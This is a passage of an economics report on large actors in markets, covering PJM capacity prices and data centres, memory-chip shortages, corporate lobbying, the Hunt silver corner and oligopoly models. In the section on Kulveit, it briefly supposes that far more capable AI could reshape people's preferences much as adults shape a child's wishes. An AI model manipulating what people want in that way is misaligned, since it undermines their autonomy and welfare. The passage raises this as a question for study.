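The cap makes the data centres' effect look smaller than it is. PJM reran its July auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72, or $776.69 in the Chicago area, and a total bill of $29.7 billion. Without data centres, the price would have been far below the cap, so the monitor's $10.1 billion estimate of the bill without them should hold whether or not there is a cap. On these figures, data centres would have accounted for $19.6 billion, or about two-thirds, of the uncapped bill.

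This calculation is rough because it combines two organisations' models. PJM also warns that it reused sellers' actual offers and does not know what they would have offered without a cap.

In the same rerun, a price 71 per cent higher would have bought PJM only 77 more megawatts, an increase of 0.06 per cent, because sellers had already sold 99 per cent of what they offered. The auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's target. PJM says this means thinner reserves and more risk, though not necessarily blackouts.

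High prices should eventually attract new power stations, as they drew old boats into Marshall's fishing trade, but so far they have not. Power Magazine reports that new plants and upgrades added 2,668 megawatts in the auction for 2026/27, 774 in the next and 525 in the latest. PJM bought 3,733 megawatts more in July than in the previous auction, but mainly because it discounted plants' capacity less heavily and fewer owners kept their plants out of the auction.

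Investors have reasons to wait. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) blames their hesitation on uncertainty about how much data centres will grow and how PJM will reform the market. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's shortage to the surge in data-centre load and global supply-chain problems. PJM also accepts that a price cap can itself reduce investment, so capping prices to protect customers now may prolong the shortage.

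A capacity price can fall quickly once supply arrives. In the market run by MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, the capacity on offer grew by 3.4 per cent in a year, led by solar farms, and the annualised price fell by more than 40 per cent, according to Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*. Other conditions also changed that year, so new supply may not explain the whole fall.

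### Paying for data centres that may not open

PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, but it bought capacity for 2028/29 about 23 months ahead. The auction price therefore depends on forecast demand from data centres, many of which do not exist yet. If those data centres never open, other customers pay most of their share of the charges.

Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* notes that PJM lowered its load forecast for 2027/28 after holding the auction for that year. In the summer of 2026 the utility company Exelon cut its forecast of highly probable data centres by 11,000 megawatts, about Maryland's peak demand. The monitor still expects the next auction, scheduled for 9 to 15 December 2026, to add another $5 billion to $10 billion to its $29.4 billion total.

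The monitor also wants PJM to take data centres out of the main auction and buy their capacity separately, and a large estimate of their effect supports that proposal. The arithmetic isn't wrong for that reason, but the choice of comparison matters, because a monitor that favoured another remedy might have removed only the forecast data centres, or only those without a signed contract.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM instead. For *Full of Cold Air*, they rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its energy model to clients, so it has a commercial interest too.

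The two explanations overlap. Suppose a market has 6,000 megawatts to spare. Data centres then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and a flawed model removes 5,000 megawatts of supply. The market is now 4,000 megawatts short and the price jumps. With only one of these changes, the market would still have 1,000 megawatts to spare and the price would not jump, so an analyst could attribute the entire increase to either data centres or the model. The monitor's $29.4 billion and the $12 billion from SemiAnalysis may include many of the same dollars, so adding them together could count those dollars twice.

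### Dearer power with other causes

Capacity charges also explain less of the recent rise in power costs than the attention they get suggests. The wholesale cost rose from $79.57 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2025 to $116.53 in the same months of 2026. The electricity itself accounted for about $24 of this $37 increase, and capacity for about $11.

A rule about overloaded power lines caused 45 per cent of the increase in energy prices in the first half of 2026, more than any other factor. Fuel and other consumables contributed 35 per cent. When a line reaches its limit and no power station can relieve it, an administrative penalty sets the price of the constraint, by default at $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Most of the violations on the highest-voltage lines involved came during a winter storm. The monitor thinks PJM often applies the penalty wrongly, by reducing the stated limits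 of its lines without good reason.

Data centres may have contributed here as well. Power lines in northern Virginia's Data Center Alley were over their limits for several hours on 26 May. The monitor's 9 per cent excludes any such effect on energy or transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026), so it is a partial figure even by the monitor's own method.

Outside PJM the evidence is mixed. The energy consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data Centers* (2026) cites Georgia Tech research that found a small average increase in retail rates in a sample of US counties after their first data centre arrived. A new customer can lower other customers' bills if the grid has room for it, because the fixed cost of the wires is spread over more sales. E3 also notes that the largest rate increases came with a fall in demand, and that a Lawrence Berkeley National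 Laboratory study found similar results except in PJM.

### Comparison with the price-impact formula

We can use the smelter's announced closure to estimate the denominator of the price-impact formula, which is the combined response of sellers and other buyers. The same method works for data centres. For PJM, s is 0.13, and removing all data centres makes x equal to −1. If the bill is 38 per cent smaller, the price is 29 to 38 per cent lower, depending on how much less capacity PJM would have bought.

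The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that existing data centres have raised US wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average, according to Shipley Energy, itself a supplier. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023.

| Market | Buyer's share | Price change if the buyer left | Implied denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wholesale electricity | 4.4% | −2% to −6% | 0.8 to 2.2 |
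| New Zealand futures (smelter) | 13% | −18% to −25% | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| PJM capacity, with the cap | 13% | −29% to −38% | 0.34 to 0.45 |
| PJM capacity, cap removed | 13% | −58% to −64% | 0.20 to 0.22 |

When the denominator is low, a given purchase moves the price a lot. The US figures are probably too low, because data centres now use a larger share of electricity than they did in 2023. The PJM figures come from one auction in which supply was almost exhausted, so they would be a poor guide to a year with plenty of spare generating capacity.

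In PJM's case the denominator also depends on an administrative choice. Households do not bid in the capacity auction, so the other buyers' elasticity comes from the slope of the demand curve that PJM draws for them. With a flatter curve, the same data centres would have raised the price less and caused a larger shortage.

A study of data centres in PJM that held the capacity price fixed at its 2024/25 level would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

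### From AI chips to laptops

DRAM is the memory in which a phone, laptop, games console or server keeps the data it is working on. AI processors need data faster than ordinary DRAM can supply it, so manufacturers stack DRAM chips and connect them through the stack to make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's ordinary DRAM and HBM, and both start as the same silicon wafers.

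Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. Suppose that makers have 100 wafers and increase the number used for HBM from 10 to 20. Ordinary DRAM falls from 90 wafers to 80, or by 11 per cent. Total memory output falls by 7 per cent, even though makers use as many wafers as before, because each wafer moved to HBM yields only a third as much memory.

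If the combined price elasticity of sellers and other buyers is 0.3, a guess in the range of the electricity figures, an 11 per cent drop in supply raises the price of ordinary DRAM by about 37 per cent. AI servers need ordinary DRAM alongside their HBM, so demand for it rises as supply shrinks.

In late 2025 this began to affect companies that sell to consumers. In December Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. That month Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte Model 5 from $120 to $145 because of memory costs, citing competition from AI infrastructure.

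Higher memory prices affect cheap devices most. If memory prices double, a maker that passes on the cost has to charge 15 per cent more for a $200 phone with $30 of memory, but only 6 per cent more for a $1,000 phone with $60 of memory. The maker can also fit less memory and keep the official price the same, but the customer then gets a worse phone.

The textbook checks on substitutes and complements would probably miss this link, because games consoles and AI servers are neither. They are linked only through a scarce input they share, which is the case Sraffa thought the one-market method could not handle. The feedback is also fairly strong. As ordinary DRAM becomes more expensive, makers earn more from it and have less reason to move more wafers to HBM, so AI companies have to pay more for HBM too.

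New factories take years to build and then more time to reach full output. In December 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* lists memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment as the main bottlenecks for data centres and forecasts that the shortages will last some years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

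### How the two shortages affect each other

The agency has lowered its outlook for data centres' electricity use because of these bottlenecks. Electricity and memory are complements, so a shortage of one reduces demand for the other and eases any shortage of it. A company that cannot get memory installs fewer computers and needs less power, while one that cannot get a grid connection needs fewer chips.

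The two-market equations can include this if the AI boom pushes up both prices directly. Suppose it would raise the price of power by 30 per cent if chip prices stayed fixed, and the price of memory by 50 per cent if power prices stayed fixed. Each 1 per cent rise in either price also takes 0.2 per cent off the other:

p₁ = 30 − 0.2·p₂

p₂ = 50 − 0.2·p₁

The solution is a rise of about 21 per cent for power and 46 per cent for memory. A forecaster who studied electricity alone would have predicted 30 per cent, overstating the rise by nearly half. The one-market answer is too high here because the shock hits both markets and each shortage holds back demand in the other. In the corn and wheat case, it was too low.

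These numbers are invented, but the same mistake could affect PJM's auctions. If PJM's load forecast adds up the data centres that companies would like to build and doesn't allow enough for the limited supply of chips to fill them, customers will pay for capacity that nobody uses.

### Who the large actor is

The large actor in both markets is a group of competing firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The people who run these firms, not AI systems, decide to build data centres, sign power contracts and order chips. AI is the reason they buy electricity and chips, much as demand for cans and aircraft parts is the reason a smelter buys electricity.

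The firms also buy for purposes other than AI. The monitor's figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs or process payments, and don't separate out AI's share of the $6.3 billion. The International Energy Agency expects facilities designed for AI to account for about 75 per cent of the growth in data centres' electricity use worldwide up to 2030. That forecast covers only growth, so the 75 per cent can't be applied to the present total.

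If ten equal firms owned all the data centres in PJM's forecast, each would account for about 1.3 per cent of the peak. If one of them had cancelled all its plans before the July auction, PJM would still have been about 4,800 megawatts short of its target, and the price would probably have stayed at the cap. Each firm could therefore reasonably treat the price as given, although the ten together added $6.3 billion to the charges.

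## Checking whether laws, politics and tastes stay fixed

PJM's last three capacity auctions all ended at the price cap it had agreed on with the governor of Pennsylvania. A forecaster who knew every elasticity exactly but held the auction's rules constant would still have got all three prices wrong.

A large actor can get laws changed in its favour, and governments, exchanges and voters can change them in response to its actions. General-equilibrium models usually handle this no better than partial-equilibrium ones, because they also hold the rules fixed.

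### Market power and political power

In the textbook theory, a firm turns inputs into outputs and has no more authority over anyone than a customer has over a grocer. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, thinks this may describe small companies reasonably well, but not global ones, which have considerable power over the rules they work under. He argues that market power increases both a firm's ability to gain political power and its need for it.

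A firm's ability to influence officials comes partly from being sure to survive. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare, so firms use other means, such as the unspoken promise of a future job. An official will believe that promise only if the firm seems certain to be around in ten years. Zingales adds that a town's main employer has political influence even if it sells its product in a competitive market elsewhere. The Tiwai Point smelter, which both of New Zealand's main parties promised to keep open, fits this description.

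A firm that earns large profits from its position in the market has a greater need for political power, because politicians or better-connected rivals could take those profits away. Zingales calls the result a "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. The firm uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money.

His oldest example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. It kept extending the monopoly through lobbying, bribes and a loan of £3.2 million to the Treasury, and kept the last part, the tea trade, until 1833. An analyst in 1600 who assumed the monopoly would end after 15 years would have been wrong by more than two centuries.

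A more recent case is the 1998 merger of the bank Citicorp with the insurer Travelers, when American law prohibited such mergers. The head of Travelers said that talks with the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had convinced him the law would not be a problem. The following year, the House of Representatives voted 343 to 86 to change it.

Companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying for such a large effect. Google spent $16 million on it in 2014, or 0.02 per cent of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales suggests that firms need little money because the opposition is disorganised and, in large part, because officials fear being shut out of business jobs later. He therefore recommends judging firms' power by what they get rather than by what they spend.

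This advice is sensible but makes the theory harder to test. Zingales asks, for example, whether Google's frequent visits to the White House influenced the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop an antitrust case against it. They may have, but the commissioners could also have had honest doubts about the case, and the outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What firms do after a merger

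Mergers offer a better test, because they change a firm's market power on a known date. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, begin with a model of why a merger should increase lobbying. Suppose that an industry can persuade the government to restrict a competing product, so that buyers will pay $1 more for any given quantity of what the industry sells. If many firms compete, most of that dollar disappears, because each firm sells more and the price falls again. In the model, the industry's total profit is

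profit = n × (A + R − 1)² ÷ (n + 1)²

where n is the number of equal firms, A is the size of the market, R is the value of the favourable rule and 1 is the cost of making each unit. The table uses invented numbers, with A at 11 and R rising from 0 to 1.

| Firms in the industry | Total profit without the rule | Total profit with the rule | What the rule is worth to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
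| 1 | 25.00 | 30.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 22.22 | 26.89 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 8.26 | 10.00 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.21 |

The same rule is worth 25 times as much to a monopoly as to an industry of 100 firms. Each of those firms would also have to rely on the others to pay their share of the lobbying.

To check this against real companies, Cowgill and his co-authors combined records of American mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017 for about 15,000 firms. A firm that buys another will spend more on lobbying than it did alone, so from the start of the period they added together the lobbying of firms that would eventually merge with each other, and checked whether the total changed when the merger happened. They also controlled for revenue.

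The average merger was followed by $70,000 to $180,000 more lobbying spending per half-year, an increase of roughly 15 to 35 per cent. Merging firms were also 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their own lobbying office for the first time, a large change given that only 8 per cent of firms lobbied at all at the start. Once a firm had such an office, it lobbied in 87 per cent of the remaining half-years. Campaign contributions also rose after mergers, but this result was weaker and did not hold in every version of the analysis.

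Companies choose when to merge, so something else could affect both the timing of mergers and lobbying. The researchers tried to address this by using economy-wide merger waves, which individual firms did not cause, and found similar results. They also found little sign that firms lobbied harder beforehand to get the merger approved, or that they faced more political risk afterwards. Even so, they say causal claims about mergers are difficult to make, and they cite a study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

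The study shows that firms with more market power try harder to influence the rules, but it does not measure whether they succeed. Zingales's cases show that some firms do, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how often. For an analyst who wants to know whether the rules will hold, the most useful finding may be that firms seldom close a lobbying office once they have opened one.

### Political spending by AI companies

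AI companies have recently increased their political spending quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined federal lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia at about $7.5 million from July to September 2026. This was 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

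The total depends on the accounting method. The three companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a definition from tax law and the other two under the one in the lobbying law. The table gives the reported amounts. The second-quarter figures come from Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns on money in politics, and Meta's third-quarter figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

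| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | less than Meta |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | less than Meta |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Infobae's growth rate for Nvidia implies a second-quarter figure nearer $1.4 million, so the smaller numbers are approximate.

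Much more money went into the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own account. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

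According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Anthropic reported giving $20 million to Public First Action, an allied nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries. Of that, $21.3 million concerned Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost. His defeat seems to have cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI employees. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

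The election results are weak evidence of what the money bought. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

An analyst therefore can't assume that the rules will move in the direction AI companies want, since the companies and their backers want different things. In the short run, the money may do more to keep federal law as it is, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Holding federal AI law constant for a year or two could be a good approximation,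 while state and local rules change quickly.

### The Hunt brothers and the silver exchanges

In the silver market of 1979 and 1980, the rules changed to the disadvantage of the large actor. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil billionaire, had been buying silver since the early 1970s because they expected inflation to destroy the value of paper money. In 1979 they and several partners began buying huge amounts, both as metal and through futures. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of that year to about $50 in January 1980. By some estimates, the Hunts then controlled a third of the world's silver outside government hands.

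The Hunts' silver purchases were large enough to alarm the exchanges. If the Hunts insisted on delivery, traders who had sold them futures might not find enough silver. On 7 January 1980 the main New York metals exchange, COMEX, limited how many contracts one trader could hold. Two weeks later it allowed only trades that reduced existing positions. Nobody could open a new bet on a higher price, so the market lost most of its buyers at once.

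The price fell by about a fifth in a day, and by 27 March it was below $11. The Hunts had borrowed heavily against their silver, and that day they could not meet their broker's demand for more than $100 million in collateral. Banks lent them $1.1 billion to prevent a wider collapse. In 1988 a jury found that the brothers had conspired to corner the market.

The exchange's rules caused only part of the fall. High prices had persuaded people to melt down cutlery and coins, which added to supply, and steeply rising American interest rates made it expensive to hold metal. Gold, which the Hunts had not cornered, peaked within days of silver and lost more than a third of its value by late March. Silver lost almost four-fifths. The difference is a rough measure of the effect of the Hunts' position and the exchanges' response to it, though silver usually moves more than gold anyway.

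The price-impact formula fits the rise in price fairly well but does not predict the fall. The Hunts' share pushed up the price and also led the exchange to adopt the rule that ended their buying, so a forecast that ignored the exchange's response would have become less reliable as they bought more.

Rule changes like this are also hard to include in equations such as those for corn and wheat, where each extra dollar on one price has the same effect on the other. An exchange may do nothing as a price rises from $10 to $30 and then close the market to buyers at $45. Suppose an analyst expects a price to rise by 30 per cent if the government does nothing, but thinks there is a one in four chance that it will cap the rise at 10 per cent. The probability-weighted average is a 25 per cent rise, which matches neither outcome. It is more useful to give both outcomes and say what would trigger the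 cap.

### How governments have responded to data centres

Data centres have provoked responses at every level of American government. In the November 2026 elections, 43 cities voted to restrict their construction, NDTV Profit reports. In Congress, one bill would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. Anthropic listed that bill among the subjects of its lobbying, so companies both prompt legislation and try to influence it.

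Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring new customers that use 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. In August 2026 the state went further and paused grid approvals.

A restriction's effect on prices depends on whether it covers the whole market. If a city in Ohio bans data centres and the developer builds in the next county, both sites are on PJM's grid, so the price of capacity stays about the same. The ban changes who gets the noise, the jobs and the tax revenue. A moratorium in one of PJM's 13 states could have a similarly small effect on the regional price if developers move to the other 12. Most of Texas has its own grid, so a project that leaves the state because of a pause usually leaves that market too.

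Restrictions can also add up, as weak links between markets do. One city's ban has a negligible effect, but if most places with spare grid capacity adopt one, developers have few places left to build and the demand forecast is wrong.

Public opinion of AI also worsened during the year. In an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. A model of the AI industry that treats public opinion as fixed would have left out this change, which the industry's building programme helped to cause.

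### Kulveit's argument about advanced AI

So far the large actors have been companies and investors. In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that economists make the same mistake on a larger scale when they model a future with AI systems more capable than people. They change a few numbers in their models, such as productivity, but keep the basic structure of today's economy. Kulveit thinks sufficiently advanced AI could change that structure too.

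He first questions the assumption, made in most models, that people own things securely. In practice, ownership is often a row in a database run by the state or a company, and it depends on the state being able and willing to enforce it. A model that assumes stable property rights therefore also assumes something about who will hold power.

Kulveit makes a similar point about preferences, which economists usually treat as fairly stable and leave to other disciplines. He compares people living alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with adults. Parents can change what a child wants through pressure, but also by explaining consequences and offering new experiences. The child's wishes are real but a poor basis for a theory of free choice, which is why the law protects children. Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection from AI.

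Kulveit accepts narrow models with clearly stated assumptions, but objects when economists present their results as forecasts. He says that if a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of holding. This is correct if the assumptions are independent and the failure of any one would overturn the conclusion. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance could be as high as 60 per cent, so his figure only illustrates the danger of relying on many assumptions.

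Some readers agreed with him. One economist replied that academic journals discourage unfamiliar assumptions, which makes papers on transformative AI very hard to publish. Another thought he should have added market power to his list, because most models assume near-perfect competition and AI seems likely to concentrate market power. Others were more doubtful. One suggested that the internet had also changed the world without ruining economics, and expected any radical change from AI to take decades.

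The sharpest complaint was that Kulveit named few models whose conclusions fail. The reader who made it could not see why predictions of explosive growth, or of workers receiving a shrinking share of income, would be wrong if AI systems consumed goods or influenced what people wanted. Kulveit answered that he had cited two examples in a footnote, Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and the economist Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the chance of their central assumptions holding at about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, respectively. He did not derive these numbers, and said he had not wanted the discussion to be about individual papers.

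The complaint is largely right about forecasts of total output, because an economy can grow quickly regardless of who owns the machines or how tastes change. It is weaker for conclusions about who benefits. Suppose a model predicts that wages will collapse but that a family with $500,000 in shares can live on a return of 5 per cent, or $25,000 a year. The family's income then depends on courts and governments continuing to protect small shareholders, which is the assumption Kulveit questions.

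Changes in preferences cause a similar problem for measures of welfare. Hulten's theorem uses prices to measure what extra output is worth to buyers. If the seller has shaped what buyers want, the price is no longer independent evidence that they are better off. Acemoglu makes a similar point when he warns about manipulative algorithms. His estimate covers only the next ten years, so Kulveit's criticism applies less to it than to forecasts for the end of the century.

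### Signs that the rules are no longer fixed

An analyst can look for evidence that a rule has begun to depend on the actor under study.

- A law has thresholds, dates or exemptions that only one company meets. Zingales suspects this of American copyright terms, which Congress has extended when Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were close to running out.
- A company acts as if the law had already changed, as Citicorp and Travelers did.
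- Officials keep renewing a privilege that they described as temporary.
- An exchange or regulator starts to set limits on price or on who may trade.
- Firms in the market open their first lobbying offices, or their spending on influence grows much faster than their sales.

Lenders can provide another sign if they expect the government to rescue a company. The extra interest that they should charge a risky borrower is roughly

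extra interest = chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default × (1 − chance of a rescue)

If a company has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting in a given year, and lenders would lose 60 per cent of their money, they need an extra 3 percentage points of interest to cover the expected loss. If they charge only 1, they are behaving as though the company would be rescued two times out of three. Or they may think the company is safer than the analyst does. Comparing its interest rate with that of a similar company too small to be rescued helps to separate the two explanations.

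A bailout of AI companies is so far only a worry. On 29 October 2026, progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends badly. The newsletter *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the resolution as a warning, since nobody had proposed a bailout. Lenders may still doubt that Congress would keep to it in a crisis, and the interest they charge would be better evidence of what they expect than the resolution's text.

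## Checking whether the actor's aim stays inside one market

A company that lobbies for a favourable law may only want a higher profit in the market it already serves. An analyst who studies that market alone has to assume something like this. The generators' cheap contract with the Tiwai Point smelter violated this assumption because they benefited from it through their other sales.

A larger actor is more likely to try to influence other markets, even if its instructions stay the same. A price taker told to maximise its profit can only adapt to the conditions it finds, but a large actor with the same instruction can also gain by changing those conditions, some of which may lie in other markets.

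Suppose a trading firm holds contracts that pay it $500,000 for each 1 per cent rise in the price of copper. Shortly before the contracts pay out, it buys $20 million of copper, which pushes the price up by 1 per cent. It pays about 0.5 per cent above the old price on average, so it loses about $100,000 when it later sells the copper at the old price. But it collects $500,000 on the contracts, for a profit of about $400,000. A firm with contracts and purchases a thousandth as large would move the price by only 0.001 per cent and make about 40 cents. Regulators generally forbid such trades as manipulation, but a firm ordered to maximise profit has an incentive to make them.

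For a small extra amount of any action, the rule is

change in profit = direct effect + (price changes the action causes × effect of those prices on profit)

The bracketed term is zero for a price taker. For a large actor, it covers every price the actor can move that affects its profit. This term is also why a large buyer holds back its purchases in its own market.

### What counts as profit

Once a firm can move prices, even the word "profit" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a firm makes good A and sells it in exchange for good B. If it sells q units, each fetches 10 − q units of B, and each costs 2 units of B to make. Its profit counted in B is

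q × (10 − q) − 2q = 8q − q²

To count the same profit in A, the firm divides by the price of A, which gives (8q − q²) ÷ (10 − q).

| Units sold | Price of A, in B | Profit counted in B | Profit counted in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 2.67 |
| 4.7 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 2.93 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 13.75 | 3.06 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The firm's profit is highest at 4 units sold when measured in B, but at about 5.5 when measured in A. The firm's own sales set the rate at which B exchanges for A. Selling more makes A cheaper, so a smaller profit in B can buy more A.

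This problem does not arise for a price taker. If the price of A is 6 whatever the firm does, its profit measured in A is always a sixth of its profit measured in B, so the same quantity maximises both. Its shareholders therefore all agree that it should maximise profit, whatever they plan to buy with the money. Shareholders of the firm in the table would disagree about output, since those who wanted to buy B would vote for 4 units and those who wanted to buy A would vote for 5.5.

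The problem came to light when economists put large firms into a model of the whole economy. Gabszewicz and Vial (1972), in *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*, had firms choose quantities and let prices everywhere adjust, while consumers took those prices as given. The outcome depended on the numéraire, the good in which the economist counts prices and profits. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2023) calculated the equilibrium of the 1972 paper's main example under two different rules for counting prices and got two different answers. When they had the firms maximize their owners' satisfaction instead of profit, the result was the same as if every firm had been a price taker. That result is specific to the example and not a general law, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of aim.

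The economist Victor Ginsburgh argued in 1994, also with a two-good example, that changing the numéraire may bring a larger gain than removing imperfect competition altogether. The effect is smaller in the table's example but still large. The combined gain of the firm and its buyers, measured in B, is 24 if the firm sells 4 units, about 29 if it sells 5.5, and 32 under perfect competition. Counting profit in A would undo about 60 per cent of the loss caused by the firm's market power.

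### Large in one market and small in the economy

One solution is to look at what the firm's owners buy. Suppose they spend half their income on A and half on B. Their satisfaction then depends on their profit in B divided by the square root of A's price. It is highest when the firm produces about 4.7 units, whichever good is used to measure profit. If they spend only 1 per cent of their income on A, the best quantity is 4.01. The choice of unit matters less when the owners spend a smaller share of their income on the firm's product.

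Beginning in 2003, the Irish economist Peter Neary developed models of international trade in which a few firms compete in each industry, but the economy has infinitely many industries. Each firm knows that it affects the price of its own product, but takes wages and national income as given. Neary could therefore study market power while assuming that every firm aims to maximize ordinary profit. He found that workers receive a smaller share of income where industries are more concentrated.

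His approach suits a cement maker in a large country. Azar and Vives (2021) point out in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* that Samsung and Hyundai are large relative to the whole Korean economy, so the approach suits them less well. They also note that General Motors and Walmart have never employed more than 1 per cent of American workers, yet are often important employers locally. A firm that is small in the national economy may therefore still affect wages in the towns where it hires.

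Azar and Vives also object that, in such models, a single typical household owns every firm, yet each firm maximises its own profit at the expense of the others. No shareholder would want this, because someone who owns two rivals gains nothing when one takes customers from the other by cutting its price.

### When shareholders own the rivals too

In Azar and Vives's own model, each firm maximises a weighted average of its shareholders' satisfaction, with more weight for those who hold more shares. Satisfaction depends only on relative prices, so the numéraire no longer matters. Averaging different people's satisfaction requires a common scale, which economists usually avoid. Azar and Vives defend the average by citing earlier work, which shows that two managers competing for shareholders' votes would maximise an average of this kind.

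In the simplest version, one industry makes a single good, and its n firms employ everyone who works. Each owner keeps a fraction f of their wealth in a fund that holds all the firms equally, and the rest in one firm. Each firm then maximises its own profit plus k times the profits of the others, where

k = f(2 − f) ÷ (n(1 − f)² + f(2 − f))

If f is 0, the firm ignores its rivals' profits, and if f is 1 it values them as much as its own. A firm that hires one more worker pushes up wages for every employer, so the more it cares about the others' profits, the fewer people it hires. The wage is

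wage = output of the last hour worked ÷ (1 + H ÷ E_L), with H = (1 + k(n − 1)) ÷ n

E_L is the elasticity of labour supply, which Azar and Vives set at about 0.59 based on a review of earlier estimates. H measures concentration, taking shared ownership into account. The table applies the formulas to an economy with four firms.

| Share of wealth in the common fund (f) | Weight on rivals' profits (k) | Effective concentration (H) | Wage as a share of the last hour's output |
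|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37% |

No real economy has only four employers, so only the direction of the change is informative. Employment, real wages and the share of income going to workers all fall when there are fewer firms or when owners spread their shares more widely across firms. The result for the number of firms assumes that larger firms are not more efficient. If they are, a merger can raise wages.

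The conclusion can reverse when there are many industries. A firm that expands makes its own product cheaper, raises wages, and makes the products of other industries relatively dearer, because total spending has grown. Shareholders with a stake in those other industries gain from the last of these effects, so their firm has a reason to expand. If there are m industries with n firms each, and the only common fund covers the whole economy, wider ownership raises wages and employment when

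θ ÷ (1 + E_L) < (m − 1) ÷ (nm − 1)

Here θ is how readily buyers switch between the products of different industries. With one firm per industry and θ at 3, the value Azar and Vives use, wider ownership would raise wages only if the elasticity of labour supply exceeded 2. With four firms in each of very many industries, the elasticity would have to exceed 11. Azar and Vives estimate it at about 0.6, so wider ownership lowers wages in both cases and the exception is mostly of theoretical interest.

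The evidence that managers behave this way is weaker than the theory. Azar and Vives calculate from share ownership records that the weight on rivals' profits among the 1,500 largest American companies rose from 0.41 in 1985 to 0.72 in 2017. They assume that shareholders influence a firm in proportion to their shares, so the figures describe an incentive, not observed conduct. Index fund managers may also have little reason to press companies on anything. Azar and Vives say only that shared ownership could explain part of the rise in profit margins.

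The model still matters for choosing between partial and general equilibrium because it gives a firm that operates in one market a reason to care about all the others. An analyst who knew only the firm's products and costs would miss that reason.

### Performative power

Prices are a poor guide to how far a firm can change things when its service is free. A search engine or video site affects people through what it shows them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for such cases, which they define as

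P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions f, of (1 ÷ N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

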